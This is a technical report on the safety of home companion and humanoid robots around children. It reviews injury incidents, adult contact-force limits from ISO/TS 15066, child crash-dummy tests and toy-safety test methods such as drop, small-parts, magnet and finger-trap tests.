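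OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* states that the robot "failed to detect the child" and calls this an AI malfunction. NDTV reports only that the arm hit the boy and the routine continued. XJTLU's listing shows a depth camera and a laser scanner on its G1, so a robot of this kind may carry hardware that could detect a child. But calling this a detection failure assumes that the robot was also running software that could detect people and interrupt the dance. If nobody had connected the sensors to the dance routine, the robot worked as programmed, and a better detector would not have prevented the injury.

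The Xiangyang entry has a similar problem. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the harm to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", while the museum blamed the operator. The entry is also dated August 2026, when the press took up the case, but the kick happened nine months earlier, so counting accidents by entry date would put it in the wrong year.

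Translation can create duplicates. Lim mentions an earlier accident in March in which a dancing G1 hurt a child in "Shanxi", a different province from Shaanxi with almost the same name in English. This is almost certainly the same accident as the one in Shaanxi, but someone compiling the list could count it twice by mistake.

### From cases to hazards

The six cases give eight hazards once the details specific to each venue are removed. The last column shows how each hazard could arise in a home.

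| Hazard | Case | How it could arise at home |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy base keeps moving after contact | K5 (mother's account) | robot rolls onto the foot of a toddler sitting on the floor |
| Child runs into a robot that is steering away | K5 (maker's account) | a game of chase |
| Mistaken command starts a dangerous movement | Little Chubby, Xiangyang | an older sibling uses the remote or app |
| Obstacle avoidance is off | Little Chubby | an owner disables it because the robot keeps stopping |
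| Robot breaks or knocks over something else | Little Chubby | glass door, lamp or hot drink |
| Arm or leg sweeps through the space where a child stands | Xiangyang, Shaanxi, Urumqi | humanoid turns round while holding something |
| Stored routine continues after a blow | Shaanxi | robot finishes a dance with a child in the way |
| Robot leaves its planned path | Chengdu | robot enters a room where a child is asleep |

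The list is badly incomplete. Nearly everything on it is a collision, and it includes no choking, swallowed batteries, burns or trapped fingers. TechRadar's writer asks makers of home robots whether the machine would notice a finger caught in a joint. That hazard is worth adding, though it comes from a journalist's experience rather than an accident. News outlets tend to cover events that people can film in a crowd, so a child who swallows a magnet at home is more likely to appear in hospital records.

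### Using recall and injury databases

Four public databases can help to fill these gaps, and each counts something different.

Recall notices from the CPSC, the American product regulator, describe a defect, the number of units sold and the incidents the company knows about. One notice can cover a few units or a million, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of how many children were injured. The CPSC also runs SaferProducts.gov, which publishes reports from consumers, doctors and others. The agency passes each report to the manufacturer but does not guarantee its accuracy.

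The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects records from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. Each record gives the patient's age, diagnosis and injured body part, a code for the product involved and a short description of what happened. Because the hospitals are a statistical sample, the CPSC can estimate national totals from their records. It treats estimates based on fewer than 20 cases as unreliable, and a new kind of robot could take years to reach that number.

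In Europe, national authorities use Safety Gate to warn one another about dangerous products. An alert names the product, the type of risk and the action taken. Many alerts follow a failed laboratory test rather than an injury, so they are useful for identifying hazards but a poor measure of how much harm products have caused.

The main obstacle in NEISS is its product codes, which sort products by broad type, such as toys or vacuum cleaners. An incident in which a robot vacuum trapped a child's hair can have the same code as one in which someone tripped over an upright vacuum. A maker therefore has to search the descriptions for brand names and words such as "robot", which still misses every record where hospital staff wrote only "vacuum" or "toy".

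Incident records for robot vacuums are worth including because many homes with toddlers already have one. The vacuums are low, light and slow, so their records can be more useful for identifying battery hazards and ways that fingers and hair get trapped than for assessing blows to the head. Records for ordinary electronic toys are a better guide to the hazards of small parts and magnets.

To count entries by hazard, a maker can give each one a main code for small parts, batteries, magnets, overheating, pinching or impact. Some entries also need a second code for the cause. If a child pulls off a cover and swallows the battery behind it, the battery did the harm, but the designer has to fix the loose cover. The totals from the four databases should stay separate because a recall of 50,000 toys and one emergency visit can't be meaningfully added together, and the same accident may appear in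 several databases.

### Why the records cannot give a rate

A hazard list needs a rough estimate of how likely each event is, which requires dividing the number of accidents by exposure, the hours that robots spend near children. The K5 is the only one of the six robots with a published figure for operating time. Knightscope said that before the collision, its robots had run for more than 35,000 hours and 25,000 miles without a reported incident.

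Knightscope's 35,000 hours equal only four years of continuous running by a single robot. If accidents happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So 35,000 hours without an accident can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one in 12,000 hours. Ruling out anything above one in a million hours, the figure for PL d, would take about 3 million accident-free hours, or some 340 robots running day and night for a year. The comparison is loose, because PL d counts failures rather than injuries, but it shows that a clean early record is weak evidence of safety. Knightscope's hours also include time when no child was nearby.

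There is no exposure figure for the Chinese shows, and the number of shows is rising fast. 中国新闻周刊 cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and a forecast that it would exceed 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows grew roughly tenfold too, the increase from one accident in 2025 to several in 2026 could still mean fewer accidents per show.

Press coverage doesn't reflect severity either. The AI Incident Database has 27 reports on the K5, which left a boy with a swollen foot, and two on Little Chubby. The Urumqi kick reportedly did no serious harm, but it was filmed and the footage spread worldwide within days. A girl lost four teeth in the Xiangyang kick, which drew wide attention only nine months later, when her parents and the museum were disputing compensation. There are probably other injuries that nobody filmed or argued about in public.

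Public venues also differ from homes in ways that could raise or lower the risk. A home robot doesn't need to perform spinning kicks and isn't surrounded by a crowd. But it has no safety attendant, and it spends far more time with the same child, sometimes with nobody else in the room. Only one of the injured children is known to have been under three.

### Would limits or child detection have helped?

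To help choose safeguards, we ask of each case whether a limit on the robot's mass, speed or force would have prevented the injury, and whether working child detection would have. Detection counts as working if the software recognises the child in time and can override both the stored routine and the operator. The answers below are judgements based on incomplete accounts.

| Case | Robot's mass | Person hurt | Limit on mass, speed or force | Working child detection |
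|---|---|---|---|---|
| K5, mother's account | 136 kg | boy, 16 months | yes, much lower mass | yes |
| K5, maker's account | 136 kg | boy, 16 months | perhaps | probably not |
| Little Chubby | not reported | man | yes, lower speed | no |
| Xiangyang | not reported | girl, 5 | yes | probably |
| Chengdu | not reported | elderly person | probably | no |
| Shaanxi | about 35 kg if a G1 | boy, age not reported | yes | probably |
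| Urumqi | about 35 kg if a G1 | boy, kindergarten age | yes | probably |

The answers for the K5 depend on which account is correct. If the robot rolled over the boy's foot, its weight caused the harm, and a lower speed would have helped little because a wheel carrying a quarter of 136 kg presses down with over 300 newtons at any speed. If the boy ran backwards into a robot that had already reacted to him, recognising him as a child might not have helped much, although a robot that stops well before a toddler reaches it is easier to avoid than one that swerves. A lighter, softer robot would have been less harmful to run into.

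Limits do better in this table, but the first question is biased in their favour, because every collision needs energy and a strict enough limit would prevent any of these injuries. A limit is only useful if the robot can still do its job. Little Chubby could teach English without being able to smash a glass wall. A martial arts robot has to kick hard to perform, so the realistic remedy at a show is to keep spectators at a distance. Child detection would also have stopped the performance, because a robot that properly detected the children standing all round it would not have kicked.

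Safety did not depend on telling a child from an adult in any of the six cases. A sensor that stopped the robot whenever anything came within reach of its arms and legs would probably have prevented the three blows at the shows, and would have protected the elderly spectator in Chengdu as well. Little Chubby had obstacle avoidance that might have stopped it, but the feature was off. These cases favour simple sensing that nobody can casually switch off.

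Child detection is needed mainly because of strong home humanoids. Few families have had one for long, so accidents with them could hardly have appeared in the records yet, and their absence doesn't show that child detection is useless.

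## Setting contact limits for a child's body

For each collision or squeeze on the hazard list, the maker has to decide how hard the contact may be. Engineers who design for adults can look up a force limit for each part of the body. No such table exists for children, so the maker has to judge how well the adult limits apply to a child's body, and they apply least well to the head.

### Where the adult limits come from

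Most contact limits for robots derive from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people. It distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot squeezes or clamps a body part that cannot get away. In transient contact, the robot hits a body part that can recoil, and the contact lasts less than half a second.

The data on squeezing come from the University of Mainz, where researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body and recorded the load at which each person first felt pain. Older limits rested on published literature and occasional laboratory tests, according to *Pain threshold map* by DGUV, Germany's accident insurers. ISO added the new figures to ISO/TS 15066 and later copied its limits unchanged into ISO 10218-2:2025, the main standard for industrial robot installations, according to Zanella, Califano and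 Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

ISO (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots from its scope, so a manufacturer that uses its contact limits for a companion robot in the home has to justify doing so.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the values for twelve body regions, including these six:

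| Body region | Squeezing limit | Limit for a blow | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | none | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Face | 65 N | none | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg |

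The ISO/TS 15066 limit for squeezing the forehead is 130 newtons, slightly more than the weight of a typical two-year-old. Elsewhere on the body, the limit for a blow is twice the limit for squeezing, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. The specification gives no doubled value for the head and face, which a robot is not supposed to strike at all.

Factory designers can often meet that condition by keeping the robot away from people's heads. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that works between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor. The paper's safety analysis rated contact with the face as unsafe but unlikely, because workers' heads are normally above that range. That reasoning doesn't apply to a four-year-old, whose head is in the middle of the range.

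Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the limits preliminary even for adults, because the figures for blunt contact came from unverified literature. They tested 112 people of working age at 28 points on the body, pressing with a hand-cranked probe and striking with a pendulum until each person reported slight pain. With a blunt surface, the limit for a blow was between 1.1 and 2.7 times the limit for pinching, depending on the part of the body. Setting the limit for a blow at twice the limit for pinching is therefore too generous for some parts of the body and too strict for others.

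Behrens and colleagues also note that ISO's pressure limits for pinching are set at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds. At that limit, three quarters of the adults had already begun to feel pain. Adults still have some margin before injury, since earlier studies suggest that bruising and swelling start at about three times the load that first causes pain. Nobody knows whether a young child has the same margin.

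### What is known about children's pain

No one appears to have measured pain thresholds for contact between robots and young children, partly because of how adults are tested. Researchers deliberately cause each adult pain many times, and rely on them to press a switch or say "stop" when they first feel it. A two-year-old cannot agree to this or follow the instructions.

Medical researchers have measured pain thresholds in older children for other purposes. In *Mechanical pain sensitivity of deep tissues in children*, Han, Hong and colleagues (2012) pressed a rubber-tipped gauge against the forearm muscles of 505 healthy children aged 4 to 11. In the middle of the muscle, four- and five-year-olds felt pain at about 0.7 kg/cm², six-year-olds at 1.35 and nine-year-olds at 1.94. An earlier study of the same muscle in 60 adults found thresholds of 2.5 to 2.9 kg/cm². On these figures, a four-year-old's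 threshold is roughly a quarter of an adult's.

Dividing every adult limit by four on this basis would be rash. The threshold nearly doubles between the ages of five and six, which seems too sudden for a change in the muscle. The increase may partly reflect how younger children understood a request to speak up at the first "pain or discomfort". Hogeweg, Kuis and colleagues (1996) found in *The influence of site of stimulation, age, and gender on pain threshold* that children's thresholds rose with age near the spine but not on the arms and legs, which conflicts with the forearm result. Results from slow pressure on a muscle also apply poorly to a blow on the head.

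Still, the difference might be large. A factor of four would cut the limit for a trapped hand from 140 N to 35 N.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A designer can set a robot's speed directly, but not the force of an impact. ISO/TS 15066 relates speed to force with a simple model, which Zanella and colleagues derive in full. In the model, a robot of mass m₁ moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m₂, and a spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue.

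As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that shared speed as m₁v/(m₁ + m₂). The two bodies now have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start, and the difference works out as ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) is called the reduced mass. The missing energy is in the spring, which holds F²/2k when it pushes back with force F. Setting the two amounts equal gives the peak force:

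F = v√(μk)

Rearranging the same equation gives the highest permitted speed as the force limit divided by √(μk). Speed here means how fast the robot and child approach each other, so a child running towards the robot increases it.

Both masses are effective masses, meaning the share of each body's mass that takes part in the collision. The table gives a lower leg 75 kg because a standing adult's leg cannot swing out of the way, so the whole body resists the blow. That figure makes no sense for a child who weighs 12 kg. For the robot, the specification uses half the mass of the moving parts plus any load, an approximation meant for an arm on a fixed base. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that the approximation is inaccurate even for fixed-base arms. When a wheeled robot rolls into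 someone, its whole mass takes part in the collision.

A speed limit also has to hold in every operating mode. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes tests of Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, for use in a public library. Its target speed in autonomous mode was 0.3 m/s, but it moved faster under remote control and exceeded the acceptable impact force. The same could happen with a home robot that a remote operator sometimes drives.

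### Putting a child's head into the formula

Suppose a 3 kg companion robot rolls into someone's head at 0.5 m/s. The adult head in ISO/TS 15066 has an effective mass of 4.4 kg. For a child of three or four, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, use 2.7 kg. With the specification's skull stiffness of 150 N/mm for both, the formula gives these results:

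| Head | Reduced mass | Peak force | Head acceleration | Speed that produces 130 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, free to move | 1.78 kg | 259 N | 59 m/s² | 0.25 m/s |
| Child, free to move | 1.42 kg | 231 N | 86 m/s² | 0.28 m/s |
| Either, held against a wall | 3.00 kg | 335 N | none | 0.19 m/s |

The force on the child's head is about 11% lower than on the adult's because a lighter head gives way more easily, but the acceleration (force divided by head mass) is about 45% higher. Crash testers use head acceleration to predict skull fractures and brain injuries, but the ISO formula leaves it out.

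Entering a child's head mass in the formula therefore gives the wrong result. The formula permits a 3 kg robot to move 12% faster near a child than near an adult, and a 30 kg robot to move 24% faster. If the child's head were instead held to the acceleration that the adult limit implies, about 30 m/s², the 3 kg robot would have to slow to about 0.17 m/s. Nobody has shown that equal acceleration means equal harm, but this method at least sets a lower speed limit near a child than near an adult.

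The calculation assumes that a child's skull is as stiff as an adult's, but it is probably softer. Paez-Granados and Billard give the bone an elastic modulus (its resistance to being deformed) of 4.7 gigapascals in a young child and 6.5 in an adult. If the contact stiffness fell in the same proportion, the child's head would accelerate at about 73 m/s², still well above the adult's 59. The accelerations would be equal only if the child's stiffness were about 71 N/mm, less than half the adult value. That is possible, given that conference slides on the website of NIST, the American standards institute, describe a child's head as almost as soft as some muscles. But a softer skull also bends further under the same force, and the formula permits a higher speed when the skull is softer.

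Toddlers often sit with their backs to a wall or sofa, where the head cannot recoil. The third row of the table covers this situation. Zanella and colleagues treat it as a collision with a body part of infinite mass, a case the specification does not explicitly consider in its formula. The reduced mass then equals the robot's mass, so the size of the head no longer matters. The permitted speed of 0.19 m/s is lower than the speed for either head when it is free to move, and a maker can apply it without the robot knowing who is in front of it. The speed still depends on an adult pain limit and an adult skull stiffness.

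ISO also has a simpler rule, a reduced-speed mode that treats contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at that speed. By the formula, a 3 kg robot moving at 0.25 m/s just reaches the 130 N limit for an adult's forehead, but a 30 kg robot reaches about 190 N.

### How crash testers measure injury

Car safety researchers try to predict injuries rather than pain. One of their measures, the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), also appears in robot tests. It grades an injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). Level 3 is "serious", and AIS3+ means level 3 or higher. A broken shin bone can count as only level 2, or "moderate".

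The formula for the head injury criterion (HIC) uses the head's acceleration:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × [average acceleration between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

Acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g) and time is in seconds. Testers choose the start and end times that give the highest result, within a window of at most 15 milliseconds in the version used here. Because of the power of 2.5, a short, violent jolt scores much higher than a longer, gentler push that reaches the same final speed.

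Paez-Granados and Billard use a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) score of 500 as the point at which a child has a 5% chance of serious head injury, compared with 700 for an adult. 1X lists a HIC score below 250 for NEO, which would be under both thresholds if it holds at the speed at which NEO hits a child.

### Crash tests with a child dummy

Paez-Granados and Billard ran their tests at a car crash-test centre in Switzerland. They drove Qolo, a mobility device for people who cannot use their legs, along a rail into a standing dummy. Qolo weighed 60 kg on its own, about as much as some delivery robots, and 133 kg with an adult dummy on board. The child dummy, which represented a child of about three to five, was 1.05 m tall and weighed 15 kg.

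In 14 impacts, a hard nylon plate on the front of the device hit the dummy at 1.0, 1.5 or about 3.1 m/s. The 133 kg version struck the head, chest and lower legs, and the 60 kg version struck only the chest. The top speed could occur if a child running at 1.5 m/s collided with a robot moving toward the child at 1.6 m/s, which is slightly faster than NEO walks.

The table shows the estimated chance of a serious injury (AIS3+):

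| Impact | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | about 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, 133 kg | about 0% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Chest, 60 kg | 0.4% | 1.1% | 32% |
| Chest, 133 kg | 0.5% | 1.6% | 51% |
| Head hitting the ground afterwards | 38–62% | 7–68% | 0.3–99% |

The first row is based on HIC head injury scores of 10, 44 and 549. According to the paper's abstract, the chance of a serious neck injury at the highest speed was 20%. The fastest impact put a force of 2.2 kilonewtons on the dummy's shin, but the risk to the legs is harder to judge because there is no accepted way to convert that force into a child's risk of a fracture. In adults, about 1.4 kilonewtons corresponds to a 15% chance of a moderate leg injury.

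The researchers predicted that the blows themselves would cause little serious harm at 1.5 m/s or below, but a great deal at 3.1 m/s. The chest figures are the least certain, because there are few records of chest injuries in young children and the researchers had to scale the probabilities from adult data. They could not estimate damage to internal organs.

At 1.0 m/s, the peak force on the dummy's head was 810 N. This is more than six times the adult pain limit for the forehead, yet the estimated chance of serious injury was close to zero. Designing to pain limits will therefore produce a very different robot from designing to car-crash limits. Pain limits seem the better starting point for a robot that may bump the same child many times, since a product that breaks a child's leg could still pass a test for "serious" injuries. However, pain limits based on adults may not be strict enough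 for a child.

The tests also show that the ISO formula underestimates the force of head impacts, especially the fastest. With a stiffness of 150 N/mm, it predicts 630 N for the slowest impact and about 1,950 N for the fastest, but the measured forces were 810 N and 4,860 N. The contact evidently became stiffer as it compressed, which a simple spring model does not capture. The formula is a rough guide for slow robots, but makers of faster ones need to measure the force.

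### The fall after the blow

Every impact knocked the child dummy over, and the fall was often more dangerous than the impact itself. In 7 of the 14 falls, the dummy's head hit the ground hard enough that the chance of serious injury was above 50%. In another 4, the chance was above 20%.

Lower impact speeds did not prevent dangerous falls. All four falls at 1.0 m/s carried a 38% to 62% risk of serious head injury, although the impacts before them were almost harmless. The injury risk depended on how the dummy landed. One of the fastest impacts led to the mildest fall, with a risk of 0.3%, while three high-speed chest impacts threw the dummy to the ground with Head Injury Criterion (HIC) scores above 6,000, far into the life-threatening range.

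These figures probably overstate the danger in a home. The dummy fell onto concrete, and it could not put out its hands or step back to keep its balance. A two-year-old is also shorter than the dummy, so would not fall as far. But a toddler who falls beside a stone step or the corner of a table may hit something more dangerous than a flat floor.

A contact limit for a heavy robot therefore also needs a test of whether the push can knock a small child over. Neither the ISO force limits nor the HIC of the first blow measures this. A 3 kg robot can pass the test far more easily than a 60 kg one because it has much less momentum to transfer to the child.

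### Speed, mass and soft covers

Paez-Granados and Billard then built a computer model of a head impact and fitted it to their measurements. The model came within 9% of the measured peak accelerations. They used it to estimate impacts at other speeds and with other robots and covers.

In the model, a young child suffers a concussion when the robot is moving at only 0.15 m/s. The paper's supplement explains that the model assumes the child is running towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, so they collide at 1.65 m/s. This largely agrees with the crash tests, in which the dummy's head reached a peak acceleration of 61.6 g at 1.5 m/s, just below the concussion threshold of about 62 g. The dummy's HIC was very low at 1.0 and even 1.5 m/s, but that only indicates that a *serious* injury was unlikely. The concussion threshold itself is uncertain by 29 g in either direction.

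The same distinction affects the other main figure, a 5% chance of skull fracture at 1.41 m/s. The paper's main text calls this a relative speed, but the supplement treats it as the robot's speed, which puts the impact at about 3.0 m/s. The supplement fits the data better, because a 5% fracture risk corresponds to a head acceleration of about 180 g, and the dummy's head reached 194 g at 3.1 m/s but only a third of that at 1.5 m/s.

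A speed limit alone therefore cannot prevent every concussion from a home robot. A child who runs into a hard, stationary robot at 1.65 m/s has the same collision as the one in the model. Only the robot's shape and surface can reduce the risk of injury in that case, because its sensors and stopping distance have no effect when it is already still.

In the model, a rubber cover (EPDM, also used on playground floors) cut peak head acceleration by up to 82% and HIC by up to 93% compared with nylon. HDPE, a softer plastic, reduced injury levels by 29%, while stiff carbon fibre raised them by 15%. The physical tests covered only nylon, so the rubber figures justify testing a cover but don't prove that it works. Thickness also matters, because a thin cover can compress completely and leave the child's head against the hard part underneath.

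Making the robot lighter had a limited effect. At the same speed, a 20 kg robot produced about 94% of the peak head acceleration of a 200 kg robot. Peak acceleration depends on the reduced mass of the robot and the child's head, which stays close to the head's 2.7 kg when the robot is much heavier. The simple formula gives a 3 kg robot about 73% of the acceleration of a 200 kg one. Paez-Granados and Billard found that the risk fell substantially only below about 10 kg.

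This applies to a single blow to a free head. Mass still mattered in the chest tests, where the estimated risk at 3.1 m/s was 32% with the 60 kg device and 51% with the 133 kg one. It also matters when a robot knocks a child over, rolls onto a foot or presses someone against a wall.

All the child results come from one size of dummy, and most combinations of speed, mass and body part were tested only once. Earlier tests with dummies of six- and ten-year-olds also found low injury probabilities for robots weighing up to 200 kg and moving at up to 1.66 m/s. None of these dummies represents a one- or two-year-old, the age when children are least steady on their feet and most likely to be sitting on the floor.

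### Edges and points

The official limits assume that the robot's surface is blunt. Sharper shapes hurt at lower forces. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* confirmed this in tests on 37 men, who were struck on the shoulder and thigh with a rounded cylinder and a narrow wedge. It concluded that a single limit for each body part may not be enough.

Sharp shapes can also cause injuries below the limits. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped metal wedges, points and thin sheets onto pig toes and chicken drumsticks as stand-ins for a human hand. In the chicken, the pointed shape cut the skin at about 78 N and injured bone at about 95 N. Both forces are well below the limits for an adult's hand, which are 140 N for squeezing and 280 N for a blow. In the pig, the same shape cut the skin at about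 500 N on average, but the results varied so widely that some cuts probably happened near or below the limits.

Neither chickens nor pigs closely match a child. Chicken bones are hollow and break easily, and slaughterhouse processing toughens pig skin. An adult's skin is about 2.3 mm thick on the back of the hand, which is thicker than chicken skin and within the range for pigs. Thumm and colleagues nonetheless conclude from this research that ISO's limits are too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp edge clamps a body part. If the hand can move away, critical skin injuries occur only at 5 to 20 times the impact speed that causes them when it is clamped.

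A toddler who has pushed a finger into a gap cannot easily pull it out, so the maker has to plan for the finger being clamped. The 140 N figure is not useful, even as a starting point, for contact with a corner, a screw head or the rim of a wheel cover. It is also not useful for anything a humanoid picks up, because even a robot with soft, rounded hands can press a sharp edge against a child when it is holding a fork.

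## Applying toy safety tests to a product that moves

Unlike contact limits, which deal with what a robot does to a child, toy tests start from how a child treats the product. The tester assumes a child will drop, twist, pull, bite and lean on the toy, reproduces each of these actions in a controlled way, and then checks whether anything that remains could choke, cut, trap or burn someone. A robot can pass even if a fall permanently stops it from working, and it can fail if it still works but has lost a plastic eye.

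This approach suits young children and does not depend on software recognising anyone. But toy tests were never meant to be complete. ASTM International's *Standard Consumer Safety Specification for Toy Safety* (ASTM F963), the American toy standard, says that it does not cover "every conceivable hazard" of a toy. Some of the largest omissions concern toys that move by themselves.

### Simulating rough handling

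American federal rules dating from 1975 give exact figures for the rough-handling tests. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 1500.51 Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys* covers toys for children up to 18 months old, and *§ 1500.52 Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys* covers those for children from 18 to 36 months.

| Test | Up to 18 months | 18 to 36 months |
|---|---|---|
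| Drop onto vinyl tile over concrete | 10 times from 1.37 m | 4 times from 0.92 m |
| Toys that the tester drops | under 1.4 kg | under 1.8 kg |
| Bite | 111 N | 222 N |
| Twist (torque) | 0.23 N·m | 0.34 N·m |
| Pull (tension), including seams | 44 N | 67 N |
| Press (compression) | 89 N | 111 N |

The tester twists any part that a child could grip with finger and thumb or with the teeth, such as an ear, a nose or a wheel. If the part is fixed to a rotating shaft, the tester clamps the shaft to stop it turning. The tester then pulls the same part on the same toy, first along its length and then sideways. The part must withstand both pulls, even if the twist has loosened it.

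In the compression test, testers press a metal disc about 29 mm wide against places that could not touch the floor during the drop tests, such as a recessed camera. They also bend any wires that stiffen an ear or tail for 30 cycles. Where a tester could apply a force in several ways, the 2021 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the one that produces the most severe conditions.

The drop test has weight limits, and testers tip over toys with a base of at least 2,560 cm² or a volume above 0.085 m³ instead of dropping them. SwitchBot's KATA Friends has a volume of about 0.04 m³ and a base well under the limit. Under the rules for two-year-olds, a robot of that size weighing 2 kg would get no impact test, because it would exceed the weight limit for the drop test but be too small for the tip test. Its maker should drop-test it anyway, because a toddler can still push it off a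 sofa or down the stairs.

### Age grading and the "over three" label

A toy's age grade determines which test forces are used and whether some tests apply at all. The American ban on small parts covers only toys for children under three. The rules on sharp edges and points cover toys for children under eight, according to the summary of ASTM F963 in CPSC's *Toy Safety*.

A maker therefore has a reason to print "not suitable for children under 36 months" on a toy whose eyes come off. The European Union's Toy Safety Regulation forbids this warning where it conflicts with the toy's intended or reasonably foreseeable use. As with the definition of a toy, the age group depends on what a parent could reasonably assume, not on the label. Where the warning is allowed, the maker must also state the specific hazard.

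The rules are stricter for plush toys. In the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Toy Safety*, officials told Chinese manufacturers that all soft-filled toys meant for holding or cuddling count as toys for children under three. They were explaining the 2011 edition of EN 71-1, the European standard on mechanical hazards, which refers to soft-filled toys "with simple features". If a maker's advertisements show small children hugging its plush robot, it would not be convincing to argue that the robot falls outside this rule because wheels and cameras are not simple features, or because a hard chassis under fur is not soft filling.

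Even an accurate "over three" label works less well on a roaming robot than on a box of building bricks, because a parent can keep the bricks on a high shelf while the robot moves around the home. The Regulation's general safety requirement protects "users or other persons", so the maker of a toy for an older child also has to consider a baby in the same home. The simplest solution is to test any roaming toy as if it were for children under three.

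### Parts, batteries and magnets that come loose

After the rough handling, the tester collects whatever has come off and tries each piece in the small-parts cylinder, which is about 32 mm wide and up to 57 mm deep and approximates the fully expanded throat of a child under three. A piece that fits entirely inside, in any orientation and without being squeezed, is a small part. CPSC's *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling* exempts loose pieces of fabric, yarn and fuzz, so a plush robot can pass if it loses a tuft of fur, but fails if it loses a lens cap that fits in the cylinder.

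European testers also check whether a child could pull out the filling. They pull the seams with a force of 70 N and then try to push in a probe 12 mm wide, which represents two fingers. If it goes in more than 6 mm, the toy fails. One manufacturer asked the European Commission to lower the force to 45 N for soft toys, but officials replied that the requirement was 70 N. Testers use a narrower probe on soft toys that contain small parts, which probably includes plush robots with screws and connectors inside.

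Batteries are the most dangerous thing a fall can release. A coin cell 20 mm across fits in the small-parts cylinder, and one that lodges in a child's esophagus can cause severe burns within about two hours. Under the Regulation, any battery that counts as a small part must be accessible only with a tool, unless the maker seals in a rechargeable battery that only an independent professional can replace. A robot passes only if its battery compartment stays shut after the drop tests, since a screw cannot hold it closed if the surrounding plastic cracks.

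In the United States, ASTM F963 has its own requirements for battery access, overheating and chargers. Products that are not toys come under Reese's Law, a 2022 statute on button cells and coin cells. The resulting federal rule requires either a tool or two separate, simultaneous hand movements to open the battery compartment. A maker that avoids the toy rules by selling its robot to adults must still secure any button cell, including one in the remote control.

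Two swallowed magnets can attract each other through the walls of the intestine and perforate it. Testers calculate a magnet's flux index by squaring the field strength at its surface, in kilogauss, and multiplying by the area of its pole in square millimetres. The index must be below 50 if the magnet, or the part containing it, fits in the small-parts cylinder. A disc 5 mm wide with a surface field of 3 kilogauss has an index of about 177, so a small magnet used to attach a robot's hat or bow tie could easily fail.

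A toy for children under three also needs a strangulation warning if it has an electrical cable longer than 300 mm. Testers must assess any metal point or wire less than 2 mm thick on these toys as a possible hazard, even if it passes the standard sharp-point test. This rule could affect a robot with a thin antenna or a wire stiffener in its ear.

### Finger traps at joints and wheels

A gap can be safe because it is too narrow for a finger or because it is wide enough for the finger to move freely. Toy standards test this with two rods. If a rod 5 mm in diameter fits into the gap, a 12 mm rod must fit too. A gap at a hinge must pass in every position, so the tester moves the joint through its whole range. The European Commission's answers apply the same rule to the space between a wheel and the body if a finger could be crushed there.

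At the same question session, a manufacturer complained that a European authority had failed a toy after pushing a 5 mm rod hard into a 4.6 mm opening. The officials replied that the standard means "freely inserted", so the rod has to go in without force.

The European hinge rule exempts parts lighter than 250 g, according to STC's *Moveable Parts & Hinge-Line Clearance Requirements of Different Countries for Toys Testing*, a Hong Kong laboratory's comparison of the 2018 European and 2017 American editions of the toy standards. The exemption makes sense for a lid that falls shut under its own weight, but not for a part driven by a motor. A 100 g arm weighs about 1 N, but if its motor produces a torque of 0.5 N·m, it can press on a finger 1 cm from the hinge with 50 N. If children tolerate a quarter of the force that adults do, the limit for a child's trapped hand would be 35 N, and this arm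 would exceed it.

American rules leave less of a gap here. They have a similar exemption for light hinged parts, but STC also lists a general rule, with no minimum weight, on clearances between moving segments.

A separate European clause requires makers to enclose driving mechanisms, such as motors and gears, so that they don't crush fingers or expose sharp edges, even after the drop and impact tests. The American version applies only to toys for children aged 60 months or less. Neither version in STC's comparison sets a force at which pinching becomes crushing, so the maker of a motorised arm has to choose and justify a limit.

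The rods also represent fingers, not hair. A 4 mm slot beside a turning axle passes the test, but long hair can get in and wind round the axle.

The tests are also weak on wear. A toy-chest lid has to work safely through 7,000 openings and closings, but STC lists no such test for a motorised joint. A robot that waves 100 times a day reaches 7,000 movements in ten weeks. The Regulation requires toys to stay safe throughout their foreseeable period of use, so the maker should run the joints until they are worn before measuring the gaps.

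### Motors that stall and heat up

Children often hold on to a toy's moving arm. The motor then stalls, and because it is no longer doing mechanical work, all the electrical power it draws becomes heat. A 6-volt motor with a winding resistance of 6 ohms draws 1 ampere when stalled and produces 6 watts of heat. This is not much heat in open air, but fur and padding trap it.

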